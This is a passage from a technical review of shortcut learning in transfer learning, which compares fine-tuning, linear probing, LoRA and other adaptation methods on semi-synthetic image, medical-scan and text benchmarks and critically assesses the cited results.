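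A similar approach helped with objects that were under-represented in the source data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned an ImageNet network on 128 images and tested it on Dollar Street, a collection of images of household objects from countries with a wide range of incomes. When they raised the share of Dollar Street images in the fine-tuning set from 10% to 20% (about 13 to 26 images), accuracy rose from 8.4% to 21.7%. A network pre-trained on a more geographically diverse collection reached 13.1% when 10% of the fine-tuning images came from Dollar Street.

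Wang and Russakovsky suggest that their results differ from those of Salman and colleagues because Salman and colleagues froze layers. That can only be part of the explanation, since Salman and colleagues also found inherited reliance after full fine-tuning. The content of the target data matters too. Wang and Russakovsky's faces included both men and women, so training could change how the network used gender. The target photographs of cats and dogs contained no people, and Lubana and colleagues' target photographs contained no boxes.

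The result on balanced CelebA faces is harder to reconcile, because the bias survived full fine-tuning even though the faces included men and women. This may be because Salman and colleagues had pre-trained the network to judge age with gender as a clue, so its age features were probably partly gender features. MoCo had no such training, and some of the bias that Wang and Russakovsky corrected must have come from the 20% share in the target data. The papers also set different standards. Salman and colleagues looked for any more bias than in a control network, while Wang and Russakovsky asked whether the gap could become small without much loss of accuracy.

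Together, the results favour training all layers on target images that include the suspected shortcut in every class. The charity would need to photograph boots, kettles and everything else on red cloth, which is easy once somebody suspects the colour red. This does not help with a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Even when the bias is known, *SWiFT* (2025), which includes tests on chest X-rays, reports that full fine-tuning on balanced data reduced it inconsistently. Retraining only the last layer generally gave better accuracy and less bias, but accuracy was poor in some cases, which the paper attributes to extractors that had not separated the useful features from the biased ones.

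### When the target data contain the shortcut

Fine-tuning cannot be expected to remove a shortcut that also works in the target data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a network that relied on text in the corners of chest X-rays, which correlated with disease prevalence at each hospital. After full fine-tuning on data with the same correlation, the network still relied on the text in 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. The share of affected images rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, which is consistent with two of 200 images recovering and four becoming newly affected.

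Trivedi and colleagues studied shortcuts that exist only in the target data. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet with MoCo v2 and adapted it to their ten-class dominoes, in which the digit matched the photograph in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They tested linear probing, fine-tuning, and a combination that first trains a linear head on the frozen extractor and then fine-tunes the whole network.

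The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, on new STL-10 photographs with random digits. The figures in brackets are for the same kind of photograph with matching digits.

| Adaptation | 95% agreement | 99% agreement | 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79 (92) | 79 (94) | 77 (95) |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 84 (98) | 78 (95) | 75 (96) |
| Fine-tuning | 60 (98) | 36 (99) | 27 (98) |
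| Training from scratch | 18 (91) | 12 (96) | 11 (94) |

Ordinary test accuracy would not have shown these differences, because every method scored between 95% and just under 100% on CIFAR-10 dominoes with matching digits. Fine-tuning scored very well on matching digits from either collection but lost most of its accuracy on random digits.

Pre-training explains why all three ways of adapting the network beat training from scratch. The extractor had already learned features of birds, trucks and ships from ImageNet, so it could use the photograph much more easily than a network with random weights could. The ResNet-18 trained on dogs and cats in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* benefited from ImageNet weights in the same way. Linear probing cannot damage these features, because it changes only the head. The head still used the digits to some extent, since random digits lowered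 its score by between 12 and 18 points.

Fine-tuning without a probe starts with a random head. The first errors are large and have little to do with the quality of the extractor, but the updates still change the extractor, which researchers call feature distortion. Once the digit helps reduce the loss, further updates strengthen the features that detect it. Training a head first avoids much of this, because most predictions are already right when the extractor begins to change, so the updates are small.

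The agreement rate determines whether those later updates help. At 95%, one training image in 20 has the wrong digit. If the training set has 50,000 images, the network must use the photograph to classify 2,500 of them correctly, and fine-tuning can adjust its ImageNet features to small CIFAR-10 pictures. At 99%, there would be 500 such images. At 100% there are none, so further updates can use the digit as much as the photograph, and it is safer to keep the extractor frozen.

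The combined method took first place at 95% agreement because it recognised the photographs better overall, not because it relied less on the digit. Replacing matching digits with random ones lowered its score by about 14 points, compared with 12 for linear probing. At 99% and 100%, the two methods differ by only one or two points, which is small for three runs. Both differ far more from plain fine-tuning, so that finding is firmer.

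Trivedi and colleagues also tried to make the initial head rely less on simple features. One variant shifts each image's internal vector slightly in the direction that most alters the prediction, and trains the head to keep its prediction stable. Another uses the shift that makes the prediction most uncertain. A third trains several sparse heads, each using few features, and averages their weights. Fine-tuning from these heads improved accuracy with random digits by at least two points over the ordinary combined method. They modified the probe rather than the later fine-tuning because a head that already solves the task using the digit sends almost no training signal back to the features that describe the photograph.

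Linear probing did well here because the extractor had learned about objects from ImageNet and the shortcut was new to it. This does not make linear probing generally safe. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the extractor had already learned the shortcut, and freezing the extractor gave the worst results. Pre-training the extractor on handwritten digits would probably reverse the ranking on dominoes as well.

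### Tests of newer adaptation methods

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now a common way to adapt large models, falls between freezing and full fine-tuning. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction BA, where the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 2,000 trainable numbers instead of a million, and a rank-64 correction has 128,000.

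Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted a shortcut in the target data for language models by inserting extra tokens (words or parts of words), such as dates, into texts of one class. In the most extreme test, every training text of one class contained a single date at a random position. The researchers then added a date to all 25,000 test texts. When dates had marked class 0 in training, the network assigned 24,686 of the test texts to class 0, and when dates had marked class 1, it assigned 24,488 to class 1. A model trained without the planted shortcut split the texts 14,003 to 10,997 between the classes.

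Mateos Salles and colleagues also varied the rank, and measured how much accuracy rose when the test texts contained the same tokens as the training texts. When half the texts of a class contained one such token, a higher rank increased this gain, which suggests that the model relied more on the token. When the tokens made up 10% of each altered text, a higher rank usually reduced the gain. On film reviews, the gain for the smallest model fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64. They conclude that a higher rank makes the model more robust when the altered texts contain many shortcut tokens.

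That conclusion is doubtful, because the gain cannot exceed the model's error rate on clean text. A model that is right on 80% of clean reviews can gain up to 20 points from the token, but one that is right on 95% can gain at most five, even if it always follows the token. A higher rank or longer training may therefore reduce the gain just by improving accuracy on clean text. The trend was also weaker on a set of common-sense questions, where the smallest model gained 9.5 points at rank 1 and 10.0 at rank 64. Giving every text the token of the wrong class would avoid the problem, as a conflict test does for images.

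*FiLoRA* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning and with changes to the prompt alone. Removing the shortcut features substantially changed the network's predictions under all three methods. The paper's own version of LoRA, which explicitly controls how much the network relies on different features, gave more stable predictions. Changing the training objective does not seem to be a simple solution either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares training on example answers with two methods that learn from human-style preferences. The researchers planted shortcuts in 10% or 90% of the data for mathematics, instruction-following and document questions. More shortcuts often, but not always, reduced performance, and no method was best on every task.

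Other recent methods try to find and counteract the shortcut during adaptation. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) trains linear heads on the image-and-caption network CLIP. It first removes class-name information from CLIP's image vectors and trains a deliberately biased head on what is left. That head makes mistakes on images where the shortcut misleads, such as waterbirds on land, and the method uses those mistakes to train a second, fairer head. This identifies the images that Kirichenko and colleagues needed labels to find, but it depends on the target data containing some counterexamples, and there would be none at 100% agreement between the shortcut and the class.

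Concept ablation can work without counterexamples. During fine-tuning, the method replaces each internal vector h with h − (h·u)u, where u is a unit vector representing an unwanted concept, so that training cannot use the concept. Casademunt (2025), in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, reports that this completely removed a gender shortcut in one task. In another task, where each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions and the model had to learn which to answer, the method succeeded in 10 of 16 versions. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* develops the method for large language models. The method needs no change to the training data, but somebody has to recognise which directions represent unwanted concepts.

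*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces GRASP, a method that estimates the shortcut's direction without labels and removes it from the gradients. On three fine-tuning datasets, GRASP reduced bias with less damage to the intended task than earlier methods. The paper also proves that the estimate becomes more accurate as the shortcut correlates more strongly with the task. If this holds for images, GRASP should estimate a shortcut's direction most accurately at the high agreement rates where ordinary fine-tuning did worst on dominoes.

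## Building the test for medical images and for text

Half-image and domino datasets need an invented shortcut, but researchers working with X-rays or English sentences already know some natural ones, such as a patient's sex or the presence of a common word. They can plant a cue that imitates a natural shortcut, or select examples in which a real one matches the label. They have mostly done this in the target data, after ordinary pre-training. These experiments show which of two features, each sufficient to predict the label, a pre-trained network uses more readily, and therefore what pre-training made easy to use.

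### Blurred chest X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to diagnose congestive heart failure in patients with acute respiratory failure. Their hospital dataset covered only 1,296 patients. They first checked which attributes a network could read from an X-ray. It identified a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.96, a pacemaker with 0.97 and obesity with 0.91. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

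They then picked training images in which one attribute always matched the diagnosis, and tested the networks on 111 patients for whom the two were unrelated. When sex was the shortcut, a network that started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned all its layers reached an AUC of 0.59. They trained a second network on two large public X-ray collections, then on diagnosing pneumonia from images without the shortcut, and finally gave it only a new head for heart failure. This network reached 0.73. With age as the shortcut, the two networks scored 0.66 and 0.84. The protection was only partial, since in the experiment on sex the second network's predictions still distinguished women from men with an AUC of 0.84, against 0.92 for the fully fine-tuned one.

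Selecting patients to create a correlation also changes which patients the network is trained on, so results at different strengths of correlation are hard to compare. To avoid this, Jabbour and colleagues planted an artificial cue by blurring every image very slightly with one of two settings, which indicated the diagnosis. They made three versions of the cue and measured how easy each one was by training a network to tell the two settings apart. The AUC was 0.73 for the hard cue, 0.85 for the medium one and 0.98 for the easy one.

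The table gives the AUC for heart failure on test images in which the blur no longer matched the diagnosis. Every network started from ImageNet weights.

| Further source training | Layers trained on the target | Hard cue | Medium cue | Easy cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Public X-rays | all | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Public X-rays | new head only | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
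| Public X-rays, then pneumonia | new head only | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A network trained on images whose blur was unrelated to the diagnosis scored 0.82. Linear probing after the pneumonia task matched that score when the cue was hard to detect, but scored 0.13 lower when it was easy. Each figure has a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.09 on either side, so the smaller differences between rows are weak evidence. Joint training on pneumonia and heart failure scored 0.84 with the hardest cue, 0.69 with the middle one and 0.58 with the easiest. This pattern fits Liu and colleagues' argument that a joint network can solve each task with separate features.

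Jabbour and colleagues also varied the correlation between the blur and pneumonia in the source data from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Weak correlations did little to lower the AUC. With the easy and medium cues, correlations near −1 or 1 reduced it almost to the level of the network without X-ray pre-training. Strong negative correlations also lowered the AUC, presumably because the extractor learns to detect the blur either way and a new head can reverse the sign of that feature.

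The blur settings that Jabbour and colleagues list don't seem to match their difficulty labels. The filters have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 for the hard cue, 0.1 and 0.2 for the medium one, and 0.4 and 0.5 for the easy one. If the unit is pixels, a filter of 0.2 gives each adjacent pixel about four millionths of the central pixel's weight, and a filter of 0.1 gives it even less. The two medium settings should therefore produce practically identical images, which should be harder to tell apart than the images for the hard cue. Anyone rebuilding the test should calibrate the cue by training a blur detector instead of copying these settings.

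### Photographs or scans as the source data

The choice of source data matters even when nobody has planted anything in it. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet with networks pre-trained on RadImageNet, a medical collection that includes CT, MR and ultrasound scans but no X-rays. They fine-tuned both on small medical datasets and added a cue to between 0% and 100% of the images that showed disease. One cue was a small text tag like those that imaging devices add. Two others, a smoothing filter and random noise, were too faint to see. For a natural cue, they selected patients so that being female correlated with a partly collapsed lung.

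They evaluated the networks with a conflict test, in which every healthy image had the cue and no diseased image did. An AUC below 0.5 then means the network ranks healthy images above diseased ones because of the cue.

The CT task was to detect lung lesions, with 500 images for training and validation. As the tag became more common in the diseased training images, the conflict AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for networks pre-trained on ImageNet and to 0.22 for those pre-trained on RadImageNet. With the smoothing filter, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet but only from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet. An AUC of 0.02 means the network rated a healthy scan with a tag as more likely to be diseased than a diseased scan without one 98% of the time.

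The two kinds of network had similar AUCs on ordinary test images, so the difference was not visible there. These AUCs rose as the cue became more common. On chest X-rays, ImageNet networks also relied more on the tag, the filter and gender. For gender, the gap in conflict AUC averaged 0.12. The results were similar for three other convolutional architectures.

Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that networks learn from ImageNet to use letters, because letters help identify classes such as computer keyboards. Their own control casts some doubt on this explanation, since networks that started from random weights became about as dependent on the cues in CT scans as the ImageNet networks did. Pretraining on ImageNet may therefore have neither increased nor reduced reliance on these shortcuts, while pretraining on RadImageNet reduced it somewhat because the networks learned features of scans. On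 X-rays of lung masses, the randomly initialised networks looked robust only because they tended to answer "no mass" for every image, which was correct for 70% of the images in that dataset.

Pretraining on RadImageNet did not protect against every cue. Both kinds of network relied heavily on noise as a cue in X-rays, perhaps because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. In CT scans, the RadImageNet networks relied on noise less than the other kind did. When the researchers added noise to all the images and only its level indicated disease, both kinds relied on it less, which fits the earlier evidence that harder cues have less influence.

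Differences in training time complicate the comparison. RadImageNet networks trained for an average of 141 passes through the data and ImageNet networks for 72, because training stopped when the validation score no longer improved. The validation images came from the same development data as the training images and included the cue, so a network that learned the cue quickly could stop training early. Testing both kinds of network after the same number of passes would show whether training time matters.

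### A teacher trained on clean scans

Hospitals may be able to check a small set of images for shortcuts, but not a large one. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, tested a way to use a small checked set. They trained a teacher network on 20% of the images, without a planted cue, and a student network on the rest, with a cue added. The student learned to predict the labels and to match the teacher's predictions, a technique called knowledge distillation. To match predictions at several depths, they attached small linear heads to intermediate layers of both networks.

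The researchers used 2,914 chest X-rays, half showing a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), and 1,120 skin images, half showing malignant lesions. Their cues were faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a square that moved from image to image. The table gives the AUC of the standard network before the slash and of the distilled student after it. In these results, the cue matched the label in every image used to train the student. The last column uses images from another hospital or collection.

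| Images and cue | Cue unrelated to label | No cue | Other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, noise | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.74 | 0.46 / 0.73 |
| Chest, fixed square | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.76 |
| Chest, moving square | 0.55 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.76 |
| Skin, noise | 0.52 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.73 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.70 |
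| Skin, moving square | 0.61 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.67 |

Networks trained without a cue scored 0.75 on cue-free chest images and 0.81 on cue-free skin images, so the distilled students recovered most or all of the lost performance.

When the squares were missing, the standard chest network trained with moving squares relied on signs of the disease instead, which raised its score from 0.55 to 0.70. The network trained with noise scored 0.49 with and without the noise, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about the disease that its head could use.

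Noise can also hide the disease, which makes one of the study's measures hard to interpret. Boland and colleagues compared how often a network detected disease in images that followed the training pattern and in images that broke it. On skin images with noise, the gap was 1.00 for the standard network and 0.07 for the distilled student. But it was 0.41 for a network trained on clean images, which contained no shortcut to learn, so some of the gap must come from noise damaging the image. The student was trained on noisy images, so it may also have become better at recognising lesions through the noise.

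Matching intermediate layers reduced the chest student's detection gap. The gap was 0.83 with noise and 0.66 with fixed squares when the student matched only the teacher's final output, compared with 0.38 and 0.08 for the full method. A teacher with ImageNet weights and no medical training produced students with lower AUCs for every cue.

The comparison with standard training favours distillation, because the student benefited indirectly from clean images while the standard network had no counterexamples. Fitting a new last layer to those clean images, a method Kirichenko and colleagues applied to Waterbirds, would be a stronger baseline. For a localised cue, simple augmentation could be enough. CutMix, which pastes patches of other training images into each image, scored 0.758 on chest images with moving squares, against 0.761 for distillation, but it scored only 0.53 when the cue was noise.

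### Sentences that fit two rules

The equivalent test for text uses an ambiguous training set, in which a surface cue and a linguistic property both give the label. For example, every sentence in class 1 might contain "the" and have a main verb ending in "-ing", while sentences in class 0 have neither. A network could learn either rule. The test sentences have only one of the two properties, such as an "-ing" main verb but no "the", so the two rules give different labels.

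Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), a collection of 20 tasks of this kind. They paired each of four linguistic properties with each of five surface cues, such as sentence length, capitalised words or the presence of "the". A program generated the sentences from templates, which let the researchers control both features but produced some odd sentences about unlikely events. In the "-ing" task, sentences in both classes contain an "-ing" verb and only its position in the sentence structure differs, so a network cannot solve the task by searching for those three letters.

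The test is a conflict test, scored by the Matthews correlation between the predictions and the linguistic labels. The score is 1 if the network always follows the linguistic property and −1 if it always follows the surface cue. A network that labels 75% of each class correctly under the linguistic rule scores 0.5. A score of 0 can mean that the network follows each rule half the time or that it follows neither. The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, so that the network can't score well by memorising templates.

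Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words, three for each amount of text. They also tested the public version, whose training data they estimated at 30 billion words. Before comparing preferences, they fine-tuned each network on unambiguous control tasks to check that it could learn each feature alone. Most networks could, even after little pre-training, but those pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words learned two syntactic properties poorly.

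On the ambiguous tasks, however, the networks trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface cue. Only the public RoBERTa consistently preferred the linguistic property, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time. When the cue was the word "the", RoBERTa usually used the linguistic property even though the cue correlated perfectly with the label. The smaller networks had learned to represent these properties, but learning to prefer them took much more pre-training.

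The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule, which is about 10, 30 or 100 sentences. Networks pre-trained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule somewhere between 10 and 30 counterexamples, and those pre-trained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 30 and 100. Networks pre-trained on 1 million words never fully switched. Without counterexamples, all of these networks mostly follow the surface rule, so the number of counterexamples they need is a way to tell them apart.

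Most networks relied more on the linguistic property than on sentence length, even without counterexamples, but they relied much more on capitalisation than on the linguistic property. An average over the 20 tasks therefore depends partly on which surface cues the designers included.

The comparison across amounts of text is not perfectly controlled, because the public RoBERTa was also trained on other kinds of text, such as news and web pages, and the researchers chose smaller architectures for the smaller datasets. There was only one public network, so its preference could partly reflect chance in training. The trend among the other 12 networks supports an effect of pre-training, but the threshold between 1 billion and 30 billion words is a rough estimate. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a later use of MSGS as a hidden test for models trained on small amounts of text.

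### Ease of extraction in language models

The amount of pre-training does not explain why the same network prefers some linguistic properties to their competing cues but not others. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that the preference depends on each feature's availability, which is how easily the network can extract it after pre-training and before the ambiguous task.

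They measured it by minimum description length (MDL). Like Marty and colleagues' measure of a rule's length, it adds up a classifier's losses as the training set grows, so a feature that is easy to learn has a low MDL. Relative ease of extraction is

MDL(shortcut) / MDL(target feature)

so a value above 1 means that the target feature is easier to extract.

Networks trained on the 20 datasets had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the target feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 examples in which the two features were either both present or both absent. They then added sentences with only the shortcut, at rates from 0.1% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the network classified test sentences almost perfectly.

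The network needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was easier to extract, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 used the target even without counterexamples. The relative ease of extracting the two features usually predicted behaviour better than the ease of extracting either one alone.

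An experiment on artificial sequences of ten numbers, using a small network without pre-training, covered a much wider range of ratios. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and the network reached perfect accuracy with counterexamples in 0.1% of the data. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

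Lovering and colleagues state that they did not establish that ease of extraction causes the preference. They also did not freeze the network when measuring MDL, so both measurements depend on how quickly the same network learns during fine-tuning, which is another reason for caution. Experimenters can still use the correlation to estimate, before the main experiment, how many counterexamples a pair of features will need. They could test the causal claim by using extra pre-training to change how easy one feature is to extract, while leaving the target data unchanged.

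*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to GPT-2 models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labelled examples. The feature pairs in its sentiment and toxicity tasks had ratios from 0.19 to 5.64, and the paper reports a similar bias towards the more extractable feature.

### Two sufficient rules in a large language model

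Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on 200 arithmetic examples built so that either of two rules gives the correct answer. Each example has an answer y and the inputs y − 2 and y + 2, so the model can add 2 to the first input or subtract 2 from the second. For inputs 8 and 12, both rules give 10. On the test inputs, the rules give different answers. For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

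After ordinary fine-tuning, 65.3% of test answers followed the first-input rule and the other 34.7% followed the second-input rule, so the model had learned both calculations. The networks trained on dominoes, by contrast, relied on one feature alone.

The experiment cannot show why the first-input rule was more common. Gao and colleagues wrote the first input in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so position and script always changed together. The first rule also uses addition and the second subtraction. Swapping the scripts in half the runs and the operations in another half would separate these explanations. The percentages are consistent with 190 test items, enough to make an even split unlikely for this model, but another training run could give a different split.

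The researchers then tested whether a sentence stating the intended rule could settle the ambiguity. Adding a hint such as "use the first input" to every training example helped little. When they removed the hint for testing, the model followed the intended rule between 36.8% and 56.3% of the time, depending on the rule and on whether the hint named the input's position or its script. Their own method, Contrastive Prior Steering, minimises

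L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where L₀ is the loss on the original examples, L₊ the loss when the correct hint precedes them, and L₋ the loss when a misleading hint does. The settings λ and γ control the strength of the added terms. The minus sign trains the model to make the recorded answer less likely after the misleading hint, although in this dataset the misleading rule gives the same answer. The method raised accuracy without hints at test time to between 96.3% and 100%. Changing the minus sign to a plus reduced it to between 60.0% and 96.3%, so the benefit did not come just from seeing both hints.

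The method helped less in a more realistic medical task, in which Llama chose among five diagnoses for a written case. Some training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. Misleading suggestions at test time lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and from 68.2% to 45.2% with the contrastive method. Relying on the suggestion was statistically reasonable, because in training it was right more often than the ordinary model was from the clinical evidence alone. This task therefore tests whether a model can resist a useful but imperfect cue, rather than which of two perfect cues it chooses, as in the arithmetic task.

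The ambiguity can also be in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple and a more complex logical rule. When the two rules gave different answers for a new input, GPT-4 followed the simple one. It used the complex rule when the examples fitted only that rule, so it could apply either. The model's weights did not change during the experiment, so the preference must have come from its earlier training or its architecture.

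## Judging what the results say about real transfer

A semi-synthetic experiment shows what a network does with a shortcut the experimenter planted. Most readers want to know whether the same problem occurs with ordinary source data, and whether a remedy that works in the experiment will work for them. Answering these questions requires further evidence, and there is less of it than the clear results on half-images and dominoes might suggest.

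### Can happen, tends to happen, explains

The weakest claim an experiment can support is that a failure can happen, and one well-controlled case is enough to establish it. The half-image experiment shows that a network can miss a transferable feature during pre-training because a shortcut already solves the source task. Pre-training on A led to good transfer and pre-training on AB did not, although both used the same half-photographs.

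In his 1983 paper *In Defense of External Invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook pointed out that many laboratory experiments are meant to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, not to predict everyday behaviour. They also show what can happen, even if it rarely does. Liu and colleagues' experiment is of this kind. They suspected that pre-training does not favour transferable features. If so, it should fail when a shortcut predicts the source label better than those features do, and it did.

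Saying that a training scheme tends to fail in this way is a claim about frequency, so it requires a sample of source datasets, networks and training settings similar to those people use. Fifty more runs of the half-image experiment would make its result more precise, but they would still cover only one dataset. Results can differ a lot across datasets, networks and settings. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, and concludes that remedies aimed at particular layers should be specific to the dataset and architecture.

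A claim that shortcut learning explains poor transfer from a particular real dataset requires an experiment on that dataset. Suppose the charity's network reaches 60% accuracy on the snapshots after pre-training on the catalogue, and 80% after pre-training on the same number of ordinary household photographs. Somebody then edits the catalogue to give the paper in each photograph a random colour, and repeats the pre-training. If accuracy rises to 78%, paper colour explains most of the gap. If it rises only to 61%, paper colour explains one point of the 20-point gap, even if the original network sorted the catalogue by paper colour alone. A second edited catalogue, with new colours that still match the product types, would show whether the editing itself affected accuracy.

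Evidence that a network relies on a shortcut does not fully explain its performance. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) tests systems that detect fake speech. Simple changes to the non-speech parts of recordings caused extreme drops in performance, so the detectors clearly depended on those parts. Trimming them during training removed the dependence but made overall performance considerably worse. The yellow-circle bias that ImageNet networks carried over to CIFAR-10 shows that a natural shortcut can transfer, but not how much it reduces accuracy.

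A single semi-synthetic result supports only the claim that a failure can happen. The obvious next step for a remedy is to test it on ordinary data.

### MeRLin on ordinary tasks

Liu and colleagues tested MeRLin on six pairs of ordinary image datasets. The targets were USPS (handwritten digits), CUB-200 (bird species), Stanford Cars (car models) and Caltech-256 (general objects). The table gives target accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. L2-sp is fine-tuning with a penalty for moving the weights away from their pre-trained values.

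| Source and target | Fine-tuning | L2-sp | MeRLin | Gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST to USPS | 90.8 | 89.7 | 93.3 | 2.5 |
| Street-view digits to USPS | 92.1 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet to CUB-200 | 72.5 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet to Stanford Cars | 81.6 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet to Caltech-256 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 1.3 |
| Food-101 to CUB-200 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 58.7 | 6.4 |

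The last MeRLin figure, 58.68%, comes from the paper's appendix. The main table gives 68.68% with the same standard deviation, which would be a gain of 16 points over fine-tuning. According to the text, however, the gain was 6.58 points, which would put MeRLin at 58.88%, so the main table almost certainly has a wrong digit.

MeRLin beat fine-tuning every time, but by much less than it did on the half-images. On Caltech-256 it beat L2-sp by only 0.14 points, less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.2). The smaller gains are consistent with ordinary source datasets containing weaker shortcuts than AB does, but equally consistent with MeRLin helping for some other reason.

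A control experiment by Liu and colleagues gives another reason why a gain on ordinary data does not prove that a method avoided a shortcut. They trained a version of MeRLin from random weights using only the target data, so there was no source shortcut to avoid. On CUB-200, it reached 40.2%, against 32.1% for ordinary training on the same images. This 8-point gain was larger than full MeRLin's gain over fine-tuning. Fitting the head on some images and testing it on others evidently reduces overfitting by itself. The two gains cannot simply be subtracted, because fine-tuning already prevents some of the same overfitting.

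The results on text support this. The BERT variant raised accuracy by 2.3, 1.9 and 0.6 points on three language tasks, although it started from a network that had already finished source training. The variant could therefore have affected only how the network adapted afterwards, not what it had learned during source training.

Liu and colleagues also started the full method from a network already pre-trained on the source, and it reached 55.3% on the Food-101 pair. Its gain over fine-tuning was a little under half of MeRLin's. Source training may have left the network with features that were hard to replace, as the shortcut explanation suggests, but this version also trained for much less time on the source data.

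A cleaner test would run MeRLin and fine-tuning on two versions of the same source dataset, one with the suspected shortcut intact and one with it randomised. Most of MeRLin's advantage should disappear in the randomised version if it comes from avoiding the shortcut, but remain if it comes from less overfitting. This test is easy to run with the half-image data, since A is AB without the pattern.

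### The modified probes on ordinary tasks

On dominoes, Trivedi and colleagues' three modified probes improved accuracy with random digits by at least two points over ordinary probing followed by fine-tuning. They also tried the probes on three ordinary datasets with no planted cue, testing each network on a different kind of image from those it had trained on. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on photographs from two other collections. The DomainNet networks trained on sketches and were tested on clip art, paintings and photographs. Living17 consists of ImageNet animals, and its test images show different subgroups of the same classes.

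| Dataset | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning | Same, with the best modified probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| DomainNet | 80.1 | 45.2 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Living17 | 81.2 | 71.7 | 82.6 | 82.7 |

The modified probes made almost no difference on DomainNet or Living17, though two of the three did slightly worse than the ordinary probe on Living17. A remedy for shortcuts should do little when there is no shortcut, so this is not necessarily a failure. The extractor had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes the Living17 classes, and its internal vectors hardly changed during adaptation. On CIFAR-10, all three modified probes helped by about two points. The cause could be a natural shortcut in the photographs or less overfitting, and the scores are consistent with both.

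The choice of adaptation method matters more, and here the domino results would have misled someone working with ordinary photographs. Plain fine-tuning was far worse than linear probing on dominoes with random digits, but it beat linear probing by more than five points on plain CIFAR-10. The dominoes used photographs from CIFAR-10 for training and from STL-10 for testing, and STL-10 was also one of the two collections in the ordinary test, so adding the digit was enough to reverse the order.

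DomainNet looks more like the dominoes, since fine-tuning scored 35 points below linear probing. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned network may have relied on shortcuts. However, it also scored only 76% on new sketches, against 89% for linear probing, despite high accuracy on its training images. As Geirhos and colleagues define it, a shortcut still works on new images from the same distribution, so much of this failure looks like overfitting. After a grid search, plain fine-tuning also used a learning rate of 0.0003, a thousand times the 0.0000003 used for fine-tuning after a probe. Running both at several shared learning rates would show how much of the gap comes from the probe.

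### Unequal tuning

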